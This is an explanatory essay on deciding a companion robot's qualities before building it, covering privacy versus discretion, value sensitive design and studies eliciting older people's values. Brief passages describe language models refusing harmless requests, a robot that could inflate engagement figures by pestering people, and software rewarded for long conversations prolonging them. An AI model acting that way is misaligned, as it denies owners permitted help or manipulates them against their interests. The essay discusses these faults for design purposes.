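# Deciding what a companion robot should be like before it is built

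## What is a companion robot, and what is there to specify?

A companion robot is built mainly to keep somebody company, usually an older person living alone or in a care home, and usually for months or years. Its designers have to decide what it should be like as well as what it should do. Joseph Coughlin put that decision to the public in Big Think's *Here’s why MIT scientists want to develop a robot drinking buddy*, asking readers what features and capabilities a robot would need before they wanted to have a beer and a conversation with it. Coughlin directs the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studies how ageing populations and new technology change business and society, according to MIT AgeLab's profile *Joseph F. Coughlin*. The Big Think column is undated but is probably from about 2017, since it lists Google Home among the devices already in people's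 houses and Big Think (2017) ran a related piece on robot caregivers that August.

The beer test comes from American politics. After the 2004 presidential election, pollsters explained George Bush's victory over John Kerry by saying that voters would rather drink with Bush. Coughlin borrowed the test because a colleague at the AgeLab, a machine-learning specialist then working on self-driving vehicles, had told him that he hoped to build a robot people would want to talk to, stressing the word "want". In the column, Coughlin asks whether such a robot should look like a human, a pet or a talking narwhal, what gender it should have, whether it should joke, whether it should keep its owner's secrets and whether the owner would want its advice after sharing them. Readers could answer in a short survey, which he described as a thought exercise and not a scientific poll. He concluded that "we will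 need to better understand those human qualities before we can engineer them".

That sounds like common sense. Whether designers can keep to it depends on what sort of machine they are building and what they mean by a quality. Coughlin's own list mixes several different things, including design features, such as a narwhal's body, and something closer to character traits, such as keeping secrets.

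### Social robots and companion robots

A social robot is a robot with a physical body that is built to interact with people in a social way. A talking face on a screen does not count unless it belongs to a body with working sensors and motors. A companion robot is a social robot meant to keep a person company over months or years, often with some practical help. So a robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby is social without being a companion. Companion robots themselves vary a good deal:

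- Paro is a furry robotic baby seal from Japan that responds to stroking and sound, and care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia.
- ElliQ is a talking tabletop device with a touchscreen and a moving metal head, which the Hungarian news site Origo, in *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), compares to the Pixar lamp.
- Robbie is a mobile home robot that rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room several times a day and asks whether they want to exercise, as the Associated Press reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

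A companion robot does not have to offer practical help. LOVOT, a four-kilogram Japanese robot on wheels, does no household tasks. It has a warm body, animated eyes and more than 50 touch sensors, and Gulf News' *Meet LOVOT* (2026) describes it moving around a room in search of people who might want contact. A companion robot does not have to speak either, and *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) looks for sounds that people will understand intuitively from one that has no words. ABC News' version of the Robbie story (2026) calls the home robot that is both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer.

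One reason to insist on a body is how people respond to it. *Designing social robots for older adults*, from the MIT Media Lab, cites studies in which people perceived social robots, unlike digital assistants, as helpful companions. Another reason is that a body gives the designer more to decide. The robotics researcher Bilge Mutlu told Communications of the ACM that with a virtual application the user starts the interaction and can walk away from it, whereas a physical robot "can cross the divide at any time", so people trust it less. LOVOT's designers have to decide when it should approach a person, how near it should come, and what should make it turn round and leave. A chat program on a phone raises such questions only faintly, if at all, through its notifications.

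### From a value to a measurement

Of the items on Coughlin's list, only secrets will be an issue for nearly every companion robot. People readily confide in robots. KQED reports that Alexander Reben, who had built a simple cardboard robot called Boxie at MIT, found a visitor lying on the laboratory carpet and talking to it. The man had come to Boston for the marathon, a volcanic eruption in Iceland had cancelled his flight to Munich, and he was telling Boxie his troubles as though it were another person. Reben had only been trying to find out whether cheap robots could get around with human help.

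A design team that decides its robot must respect privacy could mean any of four things. Much confusion in companion robot design comes from switching between these meanings without noticing.

| Level | What it is | The privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something a person or group considers important in life | Privacy |
| Quality | A trait the robot is supposed to show, in the service of a value | Discretion |
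| Behaviour | Something the robot does, or refrains from doing, in a particular situation | It does not mention its owner's health in the corridor |
| Measurement | Something a tester can count or score | The number of disclosures |

A real case helps show how the rows differ. Sandra Cota, who is 79 and lives in the Bronx, told Origo that when she mentions her back pain to ElliQ, the robot remembers and later asks how her back is, which she counts among the pleasant things about having it. A mobile robot with the same memory might accompany its owner into the shared corridor of an apartment building and ask the same question, in the same friendly words, in front of a neighbour. The question that was considerate in the flat would then tell the neighbour about the owner's back pain, which she may have wanted to keep to herself.

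Privacy and discretion are different requirements. LOVOT carries microphones, a thermal camera and a 360-degree camera, and a robot with that equipment could be tactful in conversation while its manufacturer stored video of the bedroom. *What Does a Meow Mean?* reports privacy worries among older people about what such robots can sense and what happens to the data. Tact does not resolve those worries. Discretion also serves values other than privacy, such as dignity. A team that writes "privacy" in its requirements and goes straight to encryption has done something useful, but it still has to decide how discreetly the robot should behave.

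There is no ready-made list of discreet acts either. "Does not mention health in the corridor" is a reasonable first rule, but it permits the robot to ask about the owner's bladder in the living room while her son-in-law is visiting. It also forbids the robot to tell a neighbour that the owner has chest pains when she has just collapsed outside her own door. A considerate person handles these cases without a rule, by noticing who is listening and what is at stake. The designer has to find a way to get the same result from a robot.

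Moving down to measurement also loses something. Testers cannot measure discretion directly, so they need a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a count of disclosures. But a robot can avoid all disclosures by never mentioning health, and then it would not ask Cota about her back. The count also depends on seemingly minor decisions, such as whether something is a disclosure if the neighbour already knew it or the owner raised the subject herself. Proxies for good company have the same problem. Participants in a New York State programme interact with ElliQ 41 times a day on average, but a robot that pestered people into answering would produce a figure just as high.

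Elicitation means drawing out what people value by asking them, observing them or designing with them, and it can be used for any row of the table. Coughlin's survey was a light form of it. Teague's *a framework for understanding future ais and robots for seniors* describes a more careful one, in which MIT and the design firm Teague interviewed older people from the AgeLab's research group about what they hoped for and feared from robots in their homes. An answer at one level does not supply the answers at the others. Somebody who says that privacy matters to her has not said whether the robot may ask about her back in front of her daughter, and she may never have thought about it. Some researchers start with the top row. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asks its title question of several groups of stakeholders, the people a robot affects,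 and draws on value sensitive design, a method that treats human values as requirements throughout a project.

### A clean floor and good company

The value-specification problem is how to state which values and qualities a system should serve, precisely enough that one person can build it and another can test whether it came out right. The problem hardly arises for many machines. A robot vacuum cleaner should pick up dirt, cover the whole floor, stay off the stairs and return to its charger before the battery dies. Its owner may also care about noise or disturbing the cat, but two people looking at the same floor will mostly agree on whether it is clean, and their moods don't affect how clean it is.

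A companion robot's success depends largely on how the person responds to it, which varies from day to day. A remark that cheers someone up at breakfast may grate on the evening after a funeral. Two residents of the same care home may want opposite things from the same robot without either being wrong.

In May 2026, Colin Angle, who used to run iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled the prototype of a furry companion robot called the Familiar. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) quotes him as saying that the next era of robotics is about "machines that can build and sustain human connection". Banino also points out that some owners of robot vacuum cleaners name them, decorate them and mourn them when they break. If people grieve for an appliance that nobody designed to be considerate, their attachment to a Familiar will not show that its designers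 gave it the right qualities.

Some features of a companion robot, such as its height, are easy to specify. MoBo, a child-sized humanoid from the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker Chery, is 90 centimetres tall. In Antena 3's *Chinezii lansează un robot umanoid copil, care promite să pună capăt singurătății*, its product director, Yvette Gao, says this is roughly the height of a three-year-old and the right height for a seated person to hug. She says her team chose every centimetre and kilogram by asking what makes a robot feel like a member of the family. One can doubt their answer, and the company's claim that MoBo "ends loneliness" is advertising, but a factory can build a robot to that height and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. Gao also promises someone who remembers, someone who cares, and, for children, a presence that is patient and unconditional. Buyers are paying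 for these qualities, but no inspector could check them until someone had defined them in much more detail.

### Replies that nobody wrote

Until recently, a designer could avoid part of this difficulty by writing the robot's lines in advance. If every sentence came from a script, perhaps with gaps for a name or the weather, a colleague could read the whole script and cut anything tactless.

When a robot uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces open-ended conversation, its developer can't check every line in advance. The developer chooses a model, writes instructions for it and sets limits, and the model composes each reply during the conversation. Many companion robots now work this way. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites research on a storytelling robot that runs on ChatGPT and a humanoid called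 Nadine with what its developers call human-like memory. "Foundation model" is the wider term for large, general-purpose models, including language models and those that handle images. Users benefit because a model doesn't run out of replies as a script does, but the specification now has to govern those unchecked replies.

It also has to counter the model's existing habits. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024) studied language models making small talk and found that, as a conversation went on, their replies became wordier (a regression coefficient of 0.10, where a positive number means that the trait increased), more informative (0.18), very slightly more assistive (0.005) and less directed at the person (−0.03). All four trends were statistically significant, though the coefficients alone do not show how much of this a listener would notice. Some participants did notice. One complained of not knowing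 how to carry on without forcing it. Another, whom the model had briefly lectured on the advantages of owning an iPhone when one's friends do, said that the conversation did not feel balanced. These complaints are about the models' talk, and a robot's gaze or gestures might or might not soften the effect in a living room.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives the example of a care-home resident called Alex, who tries to chat with a robot and has to explain that he is "just making conversation". The paper's explanation is that the model understands the language well enough, but its training has biased it towards being useful, so it treats an idle remark as a request for help. If that is right, leaving a quality out of the specification gives the robot the manner of a helpful assistant rather than a neutral one. Somebody chose that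 manner for other purposes, and it makes the robot poor company in casual conversation.

The paper's remedy is to constrain how the model behaves over a conversation "without prescribing exact outputs". It argues that small talk succeeds or fails over a whole exchange, so marking replies one at a time will miss the drift. The same holds for discretion. A filter that blocks medical words in the corridor would let through "Did you sleep any better after Tuesday?", which is harmless if a stranger hears it but quite informative to a neighbour who saw the ambulance that day. A usable rule has to refer to the information the robot has about its owner, who can hear, and what a listener could work out.

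The change in the rule also changes how the team tests the robot. There is no script to read, so the team has to put the robot through many conversations and check what it says. It also has to choose a model to start from. *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (2026) calls for social robotics researchers to build a shared framework for evaluating the candidates. It cites existing tests, including some for exaggerated refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A companion robot with that fault might score perfectly on disclosures in the corridor, but it would also refuse to talk about its owner's back in the flat with the door shut.

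## Why decide on its qualities before building it?

The case for deciding a companion robot's qualities early rests mainly on faults that no update can fix, such as its weight. If the robot is too heavy for its owner's lap, the manufacturer has to build a different one. A fault like refusing to talk about her back is easier to fix, because the developer can rewrite the model's instructions or try another model, and she may have a better robot by the next morning.

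Many decisions can wait. A team can add or remove jokes at almost any time, for example. But five choices are much harder to reverse once the robot is on sale: its body, its sensors, where its data goes, who pays for it, and what its developers train the software to maximise. Each one settles or at least limits one of the robot's qualities, and a team can easily make all five before anyone has mentioned qualities.

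### Five choices that are hard to undo

The body determines much of how comforting a robot can be, because its owner will stroke and hold it. It also reflects the manufacturer's values, even if nobody wrote them down. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023), in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics*, give the example of Pepper, a humanoid whose manufacturer wanted it to be safe, affordable and pleasant to look at, and so gave it rounded edges, few components and large manga-style eyes. They add that it is unclear how well these values match those of Pepper's users. People also differ in the form they prefer. *Needs and Preferences of Middle-Aged and Older Adults in Taiwan* (2021), a survey of 240 people, reports that 39.2% preferred a robot resembling an animal, 30.0% an adult, 17.9% an infant and 8.9% something else, so any one form would have suited the preference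 of only a minority.

A companion robot's sensors limit how much privacy it can offer. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning imagine an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are, because she might have a new friend. A simple motion sensor could tell the family that somebody had visited without revealing who it was. With a camera in the bedroom, her privacy depends on the software, on everybody who can change it, and on her believing what they tell her about it.

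Leaving sensors out can also make a robot less discreet. In a shared corridor, a robot has to detect a neighbour before it can avoid asking about its owner's bad back in front of her. A team that removes every sensor to protect privacy may make this kind of discretion impossible, so it needs to decide how much privacy and how much discretion it wants before it orders the parts.

A robot that remembers its owner's back pain has to keep a record of it, and where that record is stored determines how much privacy the owner gives up. *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots* (2026) cites research in which older people hoped that robots would remember their preferences and keep them company like friends, but worried that the same robots would invade their privacy. A robot that stores its records on board can partly satisfy both wishes. If it sends them to the manufacturer's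 servers, the owner also depends on the manufacturer's staff and security, and on whoever buys the company later. The manufacturer can store records differently in the next model, but the owner cannot check that every old copy has been deleted.

Who pays for a robot affects whose interests it serves. If a daughter pays for her father's robot, she may want a daily report on him, and a manufacturer that sells to daughters has a reason to provide one. That largely answers Coughlin's question about whether a robot should keep its owner's secrets. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions is tempted to make the robot hard to give up. Friedman and colleagues accept that values may conflict with economic objectives. They claim only that a design team can help by showing that a better alternative exists, a modest claim but probably a realistic one.

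The training target affects the robot's calmness and the owner's freedom to be left alone. If developers reward the software for long conversations, the robot will probably prolong them. This choice looks like the easiest of the five to reverse, since developers can retrain the software. But they would also have to repeat their tests, and an owner used to the robot would find that its manner had changed.

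These design choices limit how people can use the robot but don't fully determine how they will. Friedman and colleagues compare technology to a screwdriver, which people also use to pry things open and dig up weeds, but which makes a poor ladle. A care home might use a robot's camera only to detect falls, or might start using it to watch the night staff, but it could do neither with a robot that had no camera.

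### How value sensitive design works

Value sensitive design is a procedure for making such choices deliberately. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington meant it for computer systems in general. A design team carries out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and repeats them as it learns more. One of Friedman and her colleagues' cases concerned cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser.

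In a conceptual investigation, the team starts from the idea for the project and from what philosophers and researchers have written. It lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, works out what each could gain or lose, and defines the values at stake closely enough to check a design against them. Indirect stakeholders are easy to miss. According to Friedman and colleagues, designers of medical records systems often catered for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. For a companion robot, the indirect stakeholders include the neighbour in the corridor.

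The cookie team's central value was informed consent. The team drew on guidelines for research with human subjects to develop five criteria. A website should disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user should understand them, be competent to decide, act without coercion, and have a clear opportunity to agree or refuse, including by withdrawing later.

In a technical investigation, the team examines how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or builds technology that supports it better. The cookie team did both. It first checked Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against the five criteria over five years. By 1999, users had more ways to see and refuse cookies, but a newly installed browser still accepted all of them without telling the user, as in 1995. The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived,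 with third-party cookies in red and the others in green. Users could click on an entry to find out more or change the setting.

An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to find out how people understand and rank their values, whether they act as they say they do, and whether a design works for them. An interviewer who asks the older person why she dislikes the camera learns that she objects to her family knowing names, which helps the designer more than "no" would. The cookie team got its most useful result by trying out its own design. Too many requests for consent numbed people, who might then accept or refuse by rote, so the team added minimal distraction to its definition of informed consent as well as to its list of software fixes.

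A companion robot could easily run into the same trouble. If it asked permission before storing each remark, its owner would probably learn to say yes without listening.

Calmness and courtesy are on the list of values that Friedman and colleagues offer designers as a starting point. They define calmness as a peaceful and composed state of mind, so the robot should leave its owner calm. A soft-voiced robot that interrupted her every ten minutes would have a calm manner but fail by that definition.

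The cookie case shows that the investigations can correct one another. It is weaker evidence for robots because the method's developers are describing their own project and because changing a browser costs far less than changing a robot's body.

### A version for social robots

Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel found that researchers who used value sensitive design rarely repeated the investigations, although the method calls for it, and had no guidance on how to do so. They propose a process for social robots with three waves. In the first, the team identifies values by studying where the robot will work and who its stakeholders are, reading the literature, asking the stakeholders and looking at the values present in existing robots. In the second, it turns the values into design requirements, ideally together with stakeholders, and builds the robot. In the third, it evaluates the result. The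 process begins and ends with empirical work, which also comes between the other steps.

When evaluating the robot, the team first makes sure that it works and that people can use it. Otherwise, people may dislike the robot for being awkward, and the team will blame the values it chose. The team then tests whether people recognise the intended values in the robot's behaviour. Schmiedel and colleagues distinguish three faults that can explain why people don't like what they find, each with its own repair.

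| Fault | Repair | Example: owners dislike how the robot behaves around visitors |
|---|---|---|
| The team chose the wrong values | Analyse the stakeholders' values again | Owners would rather the robot kept their visitors informed |
| The values were right but the requirements were wrong | Revise the requirements | The robot never mentions health in company, even in an emergency |
| The requirements were right but the team built them badly | Revise the implementation | The robot fails to notice that a visitor is there |

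Revising the implementation may not be the easiest repair. If the robot missed the visitor because it has no sensor that could detect her, the team has to change the hardware.

The authors describe the approach as still rather theoretical, and they report no robot built with it. It also rests on their assumption that robots which reflect stakeholders' values will be more widely accepted. That is plausible, but people can accept a robot that is bad for them. The team is also meant to resolve conflicts between values before it starts building, which may be difficult. In a hospital, patients may care most about compassion and the staff about efficiency, and it isn't obvious that they can settle this before anyone has seen how the robot affects a ward's routine.

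### When nobody decides

If a team doesn't decide what a companion robot should be like before building it, the robot's body, sensors and manner will come from the engineers' habits, the cheapest available parts and, as with small talk, the training of whatever language model the team uses.

Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, looked for the values that engineers bring to their work. They used an oral-history project in which the engineering body IEEE had recorded the life stories of more than 90 pioneers of robotics, and analysed the interviews with the 27 who had worked on a humanoid. The roboticists said very little about values or ethics. They mentioned reliability, transparency and human dignity, but they talked about safety far more, and by safety they mostly meant that the robot would not physically hurt anyone.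 A robot that is safe in this sense could still violate its owner's privacy, for example by mentioning their back pain where others can hear.

Cheon and Su connect this with the roboticists' careers. Seventeen of the 27 had not planned to work on robots; ten entered the field by chance and seven came from neighbouring subjects. Most had trained in a narrow branch of engineering and contributed that speciality, such as computer vision, to somebody else's project. One recalled that when specialists have to combine their work, each says his own part is the most important. Considerateness is nobody's speciality, so it might be left out.

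Cheon and Su acknowledge that silence in an oral history is weak evidence, since interviews about a person's life may not cover their views on dignity. The sample is also limited to pioneers of humanoid robots, who may differ from the people building companion robots today.

A more direct test is to let developers and older people choose between the same robots. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Companion robots for older people*, did this with 17 residents of a supported living complex, aged 60 to 99, and 18 roboticists, aged 24 to 37. In groups of two to four, participants handled eight companion robots or alternatives and then discussed them. The older people wanted soft, furry, realistic versions of familiar animals and found unfamiliar creatures infantilising. Most of the roboticists thought unfamiliar creatures would suit older people better. Twelve of the 17 older people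 wanted the robot to talk, compared with 2 of the 18 roboticists. The older people most often chose the Joy for All cat, a fairly simple robot that responds to touch and sound, while the roboticists most often chose Paro, the robotic seal.

*Companion robots for older people* treats this mismatch as proof that design has to involve users. The result shows that these roboticists would have guessed wrong, but it doesn't establish that their profession was the reason. Every roboticist was also at least 23 years younger than the youngest older participant, and other people in their thirties might have guessed the same.

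In the follow-up, *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2021) took eight robots and toys into five care homes and recruited 26 residents, 29 staff and 10 relatives. The residents handled the robots in three sets, in random order, for 10 to 15 minutes a set, while staff and relatives watched. Everyone then discussed what they had seen. All three groups liked the Joy for All cat best. Of the 47 people who said whether they would keep a robot in the home, 45 said yes. Some staff and relatives picked Paro to keep, but no resident did.

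Paro's designers made the robot a seal because they wanted to avoid a familiar animal, which might raise expectations that the robot could not meet. Their argument was sensible, but residents' reactions suggest that it was wrong for many of them. Residents complained that Paro was big and heavy, and one told it, "You live in the water and I hate the sea". Paro also costs about £5,000, which care staff in earlier research considered too much for care homes. Deciding on Paro's qualities first did not help much when the designers' reasoning differed so far from what residents wanted.

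In the care homes, by contrast, residents and relatives were divided over whether the robot should talk, and staff were mostly against it. One staff member worried that residents would struggle to process why a cat was talking to them. A team that had read only the 2019 result might have built a talking cat. Neither study is conclusive, because the samples were small and the care-home sessions were short. The care-home study also recorded only residents who could give consent, which leaves out many people with advanced dementia, for whom care homes often buy these robots.

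### The case for building first

Some designers would argue instead for building something rough first and letting people try it. They would say that people cannot judge a companion they have never lived with, so a team that starts by asking them will collect guesses.

The care-home study gives this view some support. Residents noticed that the cat felt hard under its fur, and one said this made it look dead. According to Bradwell and colleagues, earlier research had not explored how the inside of a robot feels. People interviewed without a robot in front of them would be very unlikely to raise the point. The cookie team, too, learned about distraction only by testing something it had made.

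But a quarter of an hour with a robot doesn't show what it is like to live with. Bradwell and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which cheap robot pets kept their appeal over six months, but it covered only two sites. To find out what a companion is like after a year, the team needs a robot that can last a year in somebody's home, and by the time it has built one, it has made most of the expensive choices. Testing can also upset people if they grow attached to a prototype that the team then takes away.

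Prototypes can also distort the answers. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024) describes four workshops with 28 people aged 65 and over, who watched a researcher demonstrate a talking robot for two minutes but did not talk to it themselves. The researchers wanted to hear what older people hoped for, without the robot's technical limits lowering their expectations. The robot ran on GPT-3.5, and detailed complaints about that model would be of little use to a team choosing one now. The drawback was that the participants judged a kind of conversation they had only seen somebody else have. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, a study in Britain and Japan, combines focus groups with robots in people's homes, so it does not rely on either alone.

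The disagreement is an instance of what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control: nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they are apparent, the technology is often too entrenched to control easily. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge on the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

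People who want to build first are right that a team knows too little at the start, and a longer list of requirements won't fix that. But early choices also become hard to change, as people who want to decide first argue, and this begins sooner than a team may expect. After a year of trials with a camera, the prototype's navigation, training data and supplier contracts may all depend on that camera. A whole field can become tied to one design in a similar way. Researchers have concentrated so heavily on Paro, a robot seal, that they have little evidence about the alternatives, so a care home that wants a well-studied robot will tend to choose Paro.

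Collingridge wanted people to keep technology easy to correct rather than rely on better prediction. Staff in the care homes suggested a good example. They were worried about money, since a robot made to resemble one resident's old pet would mean nothing to the next, so they proposed a standard mechanical frame with a removable shell. Each resident could choose an animal, and staff could wash the shell. The frame would still fix the robot's weight, but the choice between a cat and a seal could be changed later.

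A team can also leave the decision about speech open. Because the answers differed so much between 2019 and 2021, it could fit a loudspeaker and keep speech switched off until an owner asks for it. This works badly for a camera, because an owner who sees a lens in her bedroom has to trust the manufacturer that it is off, whereas an unused loudspeaker bothers nobody. The team keeps more freedom by leaving the camera out and perhaps reserving a space for it. It therefore has to decide before the first prototype whether the robot must recognise a visitor's face or only notice that somebody has come in.

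## How do designers find out what people want?

A team choosing between a camera and a motion sensor needs to know what the robot's future owner would mind. The team won't learn that by asking a general question about privacy. Researchers can get more useful answers in several ways, which differ mainly in whom they ask and how much they themselves add when interpreting the replies.

### A robot that walks people to therapy

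*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes one of the more careful attempts. The study, by Vivienne Jia Zhong and Theresa Schmiedel, covers roughly what is required by the first wave of the three-wave process for social robots, which they also worked on. In a Swiss nursing home, they investigated a robot that would accompany residents to therapy, so that residents arrived on time and staff had less work. The robot would receive the assignment, find the resident, remind her of the appointment, guide her to the therapy room, keep in contact with her on the way, and hand her over on arrival. This is a much smaller job than keeping somebody company for years, but the robot would still have to make conversation in the corridor and cope with a resident who doesn't want to go.

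The researchers interviewed 23 people. Eighteen were direct stakeholders: five residents, eight caregivers and five therapists. The indirect stakeholders were three relatives and two bystanders, who had attended an information session about the project. The residents, whom the robot would accompany, made up less than a quarter of the interviewees.

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked open questions about what mattered in each task, both as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. The interviewer then showed the person 14 cards, each with the name and definition of a value, and asked them to pick the three most important for each task and explain their choice. The values were autonomy, calmness, competence, courtesy, curiosity, empathy, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and wellbeing. Zhong and Schmiedel had compiled them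 from earlier lists, including one that Friedman and her colleagues offer designers. They merged values that overlapped and dropped those, such as environmental sustainability, that had little relevance to tasks like walking someone to therapy.

It was sensible to ask the open questions first, because someone who has just read a card about courtesy will probably talk about courtesy, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. Asking about each task separately also helps, since a person may care most about safety while walking and most about autonomy when she would rather stay in bed. But even a 45-minute interview left only seven and a half minutes per task for the interviewee to answer the open questions, choose three cards and give her reasons.

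The researchers also held two focus groups of 90 minutes each. In one, five care staff, three therapists and a bystander discussed the benefits and difficulties they expected. In the other, three residents watched demonstrations with a real robot and talked about what they liked. A member of the care staff accompanied the residents, which may have helped them take part but may also have made them less willing to complain about how staff treat them.

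### How 315 codes became 22 values

To turn the transcripts into a list, the researchers gave short labels, or codes, to words, phrases and sentences. This produced 315 codes, and they merged similar ones until they had 104. For example, one code about reaching the therapy room without accidents and another about guiding residents safely became a single code about protecting residents from danger on the way.

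The researchers then assigned values to the codes. When an interviewee had chosen a card, they used the value on it. For answers to the open questions, they chose a suitable value from their list or added a new one if none fitted. A second team member independently assigned values to the original 315 codes, and the researchers resolved disagreements by discussion.

The researchers identified 22 values in total. Interviewees had chosen every card at least once, and eight of the 22 values were not on the cards: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Several of the 22, such as courtesy and humour, are qualities rather than values.

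Competence was the value mentioned most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Zhong and Schmiedel use "individuality" to mean catering for each person's needs and preferences. The robot might walk at a resident's own speed or learn which sort of encouragement works on her. Residents differed even over how the robot should enter their rooms. Individuality was not on the 14 cards, so the researchers would have missed it if they had relied on the cards alone.

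Individuality's high ranking depends partly on the researchers' judgement. Participants explicitly added only two of the eight new values, humour (from a bystander) and mindfulness (from a caregiver). The researchers identified the other six from what people said. For example, when interviewees wanted the robot to refer to a resident's life story in small talk, they linked this to the curiosity card, and the researchers also recorded individuality. That seems a fair reading, because a robot could be curious about everybody and still treat them all alike. But a team that applied the label less readily would have counted fewer mentions.

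People's explanations were at least as useful as the cards they chose. The trust card defined trust as a firm belief that a person or thing is reliable. One resident pointed to it and spoke of being convinced that the robot would keep anything confided to it private. That is closer to discretion, which had no card, and a simple tally would have counted it as a vote for reliability. People also disagreed about what respect meant. Residents associated it with being free to make their own decisions, whereas two relatives wanted the robot to show some polite authority because residents might not follow it otherwise.

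### Which value comes first?

Counting how often people mention a value is a poor way to find out what they would give up for it, because a value can matter a great deal in situations that seldom arise. Interviewees mentioned autonomy much less often than safety, but all five groups put autonomy first when it conflicted with care. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot's job explains the difference, since autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while safety was relevant throughout.

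The study found four tensions between values. The researchers proposed their own solution to each, and these solutions did not always follow the participants' ranking.

| Tension | What participants said | What the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and care: a resident refuses therapy | All groups put autonomy first, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting | Explain the benefits, accept her refusal and tell staff |
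| Autonomy and safety: a resident wants to walk back alone | A caregiver put safety first, since some residents cannot judge the danger | Negotiate, accept her decision and tell staff |
| Privacy and individuality: personal details would improve the conversation | Participants put privacy first, and relatives objected to the robot having family information | Talk about current events, and discuss personal matters only if she raises them |
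| Privacy and collaboration: staff want to know how a resident is | Caregivers supported confidentiality but made an exception for her physical and mental condition | Put privacy first and ask her consent before telling staff |

In the second case the researchers overruled the caregiver. They may be right that a resident forbidden to walk alone will feel she has lost control of her life, but this is their ethical judgement and the interviews didn't settle it. Their proposals are also somewhat inconsistent. The robot must get a resident's consent before telling staff that she feels unwell, but it tells them that she has refused therapy or set off alone whether or not she agrees. A designer could defend the difference, perhaps because a fall is urgent, but a refused therapy session usually isn't.

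Zhong and Schmiedel say that the values they found may be universal but that the rankings might not hold outside this one Swiss home. The robot's job matters too. They were surprised by how much people cared about calmness, and they think it might not come up at all if the robot ran a quiz.

### What experts put on a list

Interviewing 23 people and coding the transcripts takes a lot of work, so a team might reasonably want to start from an existing list. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, made one for robots in health care, education and private homes. They searched four databases for papers published from 2006 to 2023. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't match their search, they had 734 and kept 43. They copied out 235 relevant passages and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values.

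Six experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology then discussed the list in online focus groups, which led to several changes. Dignity replaced honour, and equity replaced equality because treating people fairly can mean treating them differently. The experts also separated agency, which concerns physical freedom, from autonomy, which concerns freedom of thought. The final version has 26 topics under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare. Each topic is positive or negative. Under connectedness, for example, companionship is positive and the danger that a robot will replace human contact is negative.

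Abbo and colleagues turned the list into a web tool, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass. A designer first describes who will use the robot, where and why. She then answers questions about each topic and receives an overview of her answers. On companionship, the tool's *Connectedness* entry offers a short definition, a discussion and five papers. The discussion covers people who felt they were "with friends" when a robot talked to them, and people who may struggle to tell living things from non-living ones. This would help a designer who had thought only about the benefits, but it would not settle specific choices, such as whether her robot should talk at breakfast.

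In a pilot study, 20 of the 46 researchers recruited finished testing the tool. They spent an average of 70 minutes on it and rated its mental demand at 69.75 out of 100. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.10 for helping them think about parts of a scenario they had not considered, but only 2.90 for whether they would use it in their future studies. These ratings are the researchers' own impressions, and the pilot did not compare their lists with lists made without the tool.

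The experts' list and the nursing-home interviews have different gaps. The experts' topics include emotional dependence on the robot, manipulation, and users who are unkind to a robot and then to people. None of the 22 values from the nursing home covers these dangers, and somebody who has never lived with a robot may not think of them. The experts' 26 topics leave out calmness, humour and competence, although people in the nursing home mentioned competence most. Perhaps people who write about ethics assume that the robot will find the right resident.

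A list made in this way also reflects the views of the people who write papers. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers whose work they reviewed were based in North America and Western Europe, and that their experts might not share the views of children, parents or caregivers. A list is still a good source of cards. The researchers in the Swiss study got more from their list by letting people speak first and keeping the answers that didn't fit.

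### Designing with people and listening to their stories

In participatory design, the people who will use a product help design it. They contribute ideas, sketches or rough models, and the researchers work out which values these contributions reflect. This suits people who find it easier to say what a robot should do than to choose between abstract words.

However, the results depend on who takes part. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop of about 70 minutes on a robot for people with an intense fear of being judged by others. Two groups of four read a story about Tim, an anxious doctoral student who practises conversations with a robot, and wrote ideas about risks, benefits and design on sticky notes. Each person distributed four marks among the ideas, and each group presented its favourites.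 The first author then coded the notes for values, and the team discussed the codes until they agreed.

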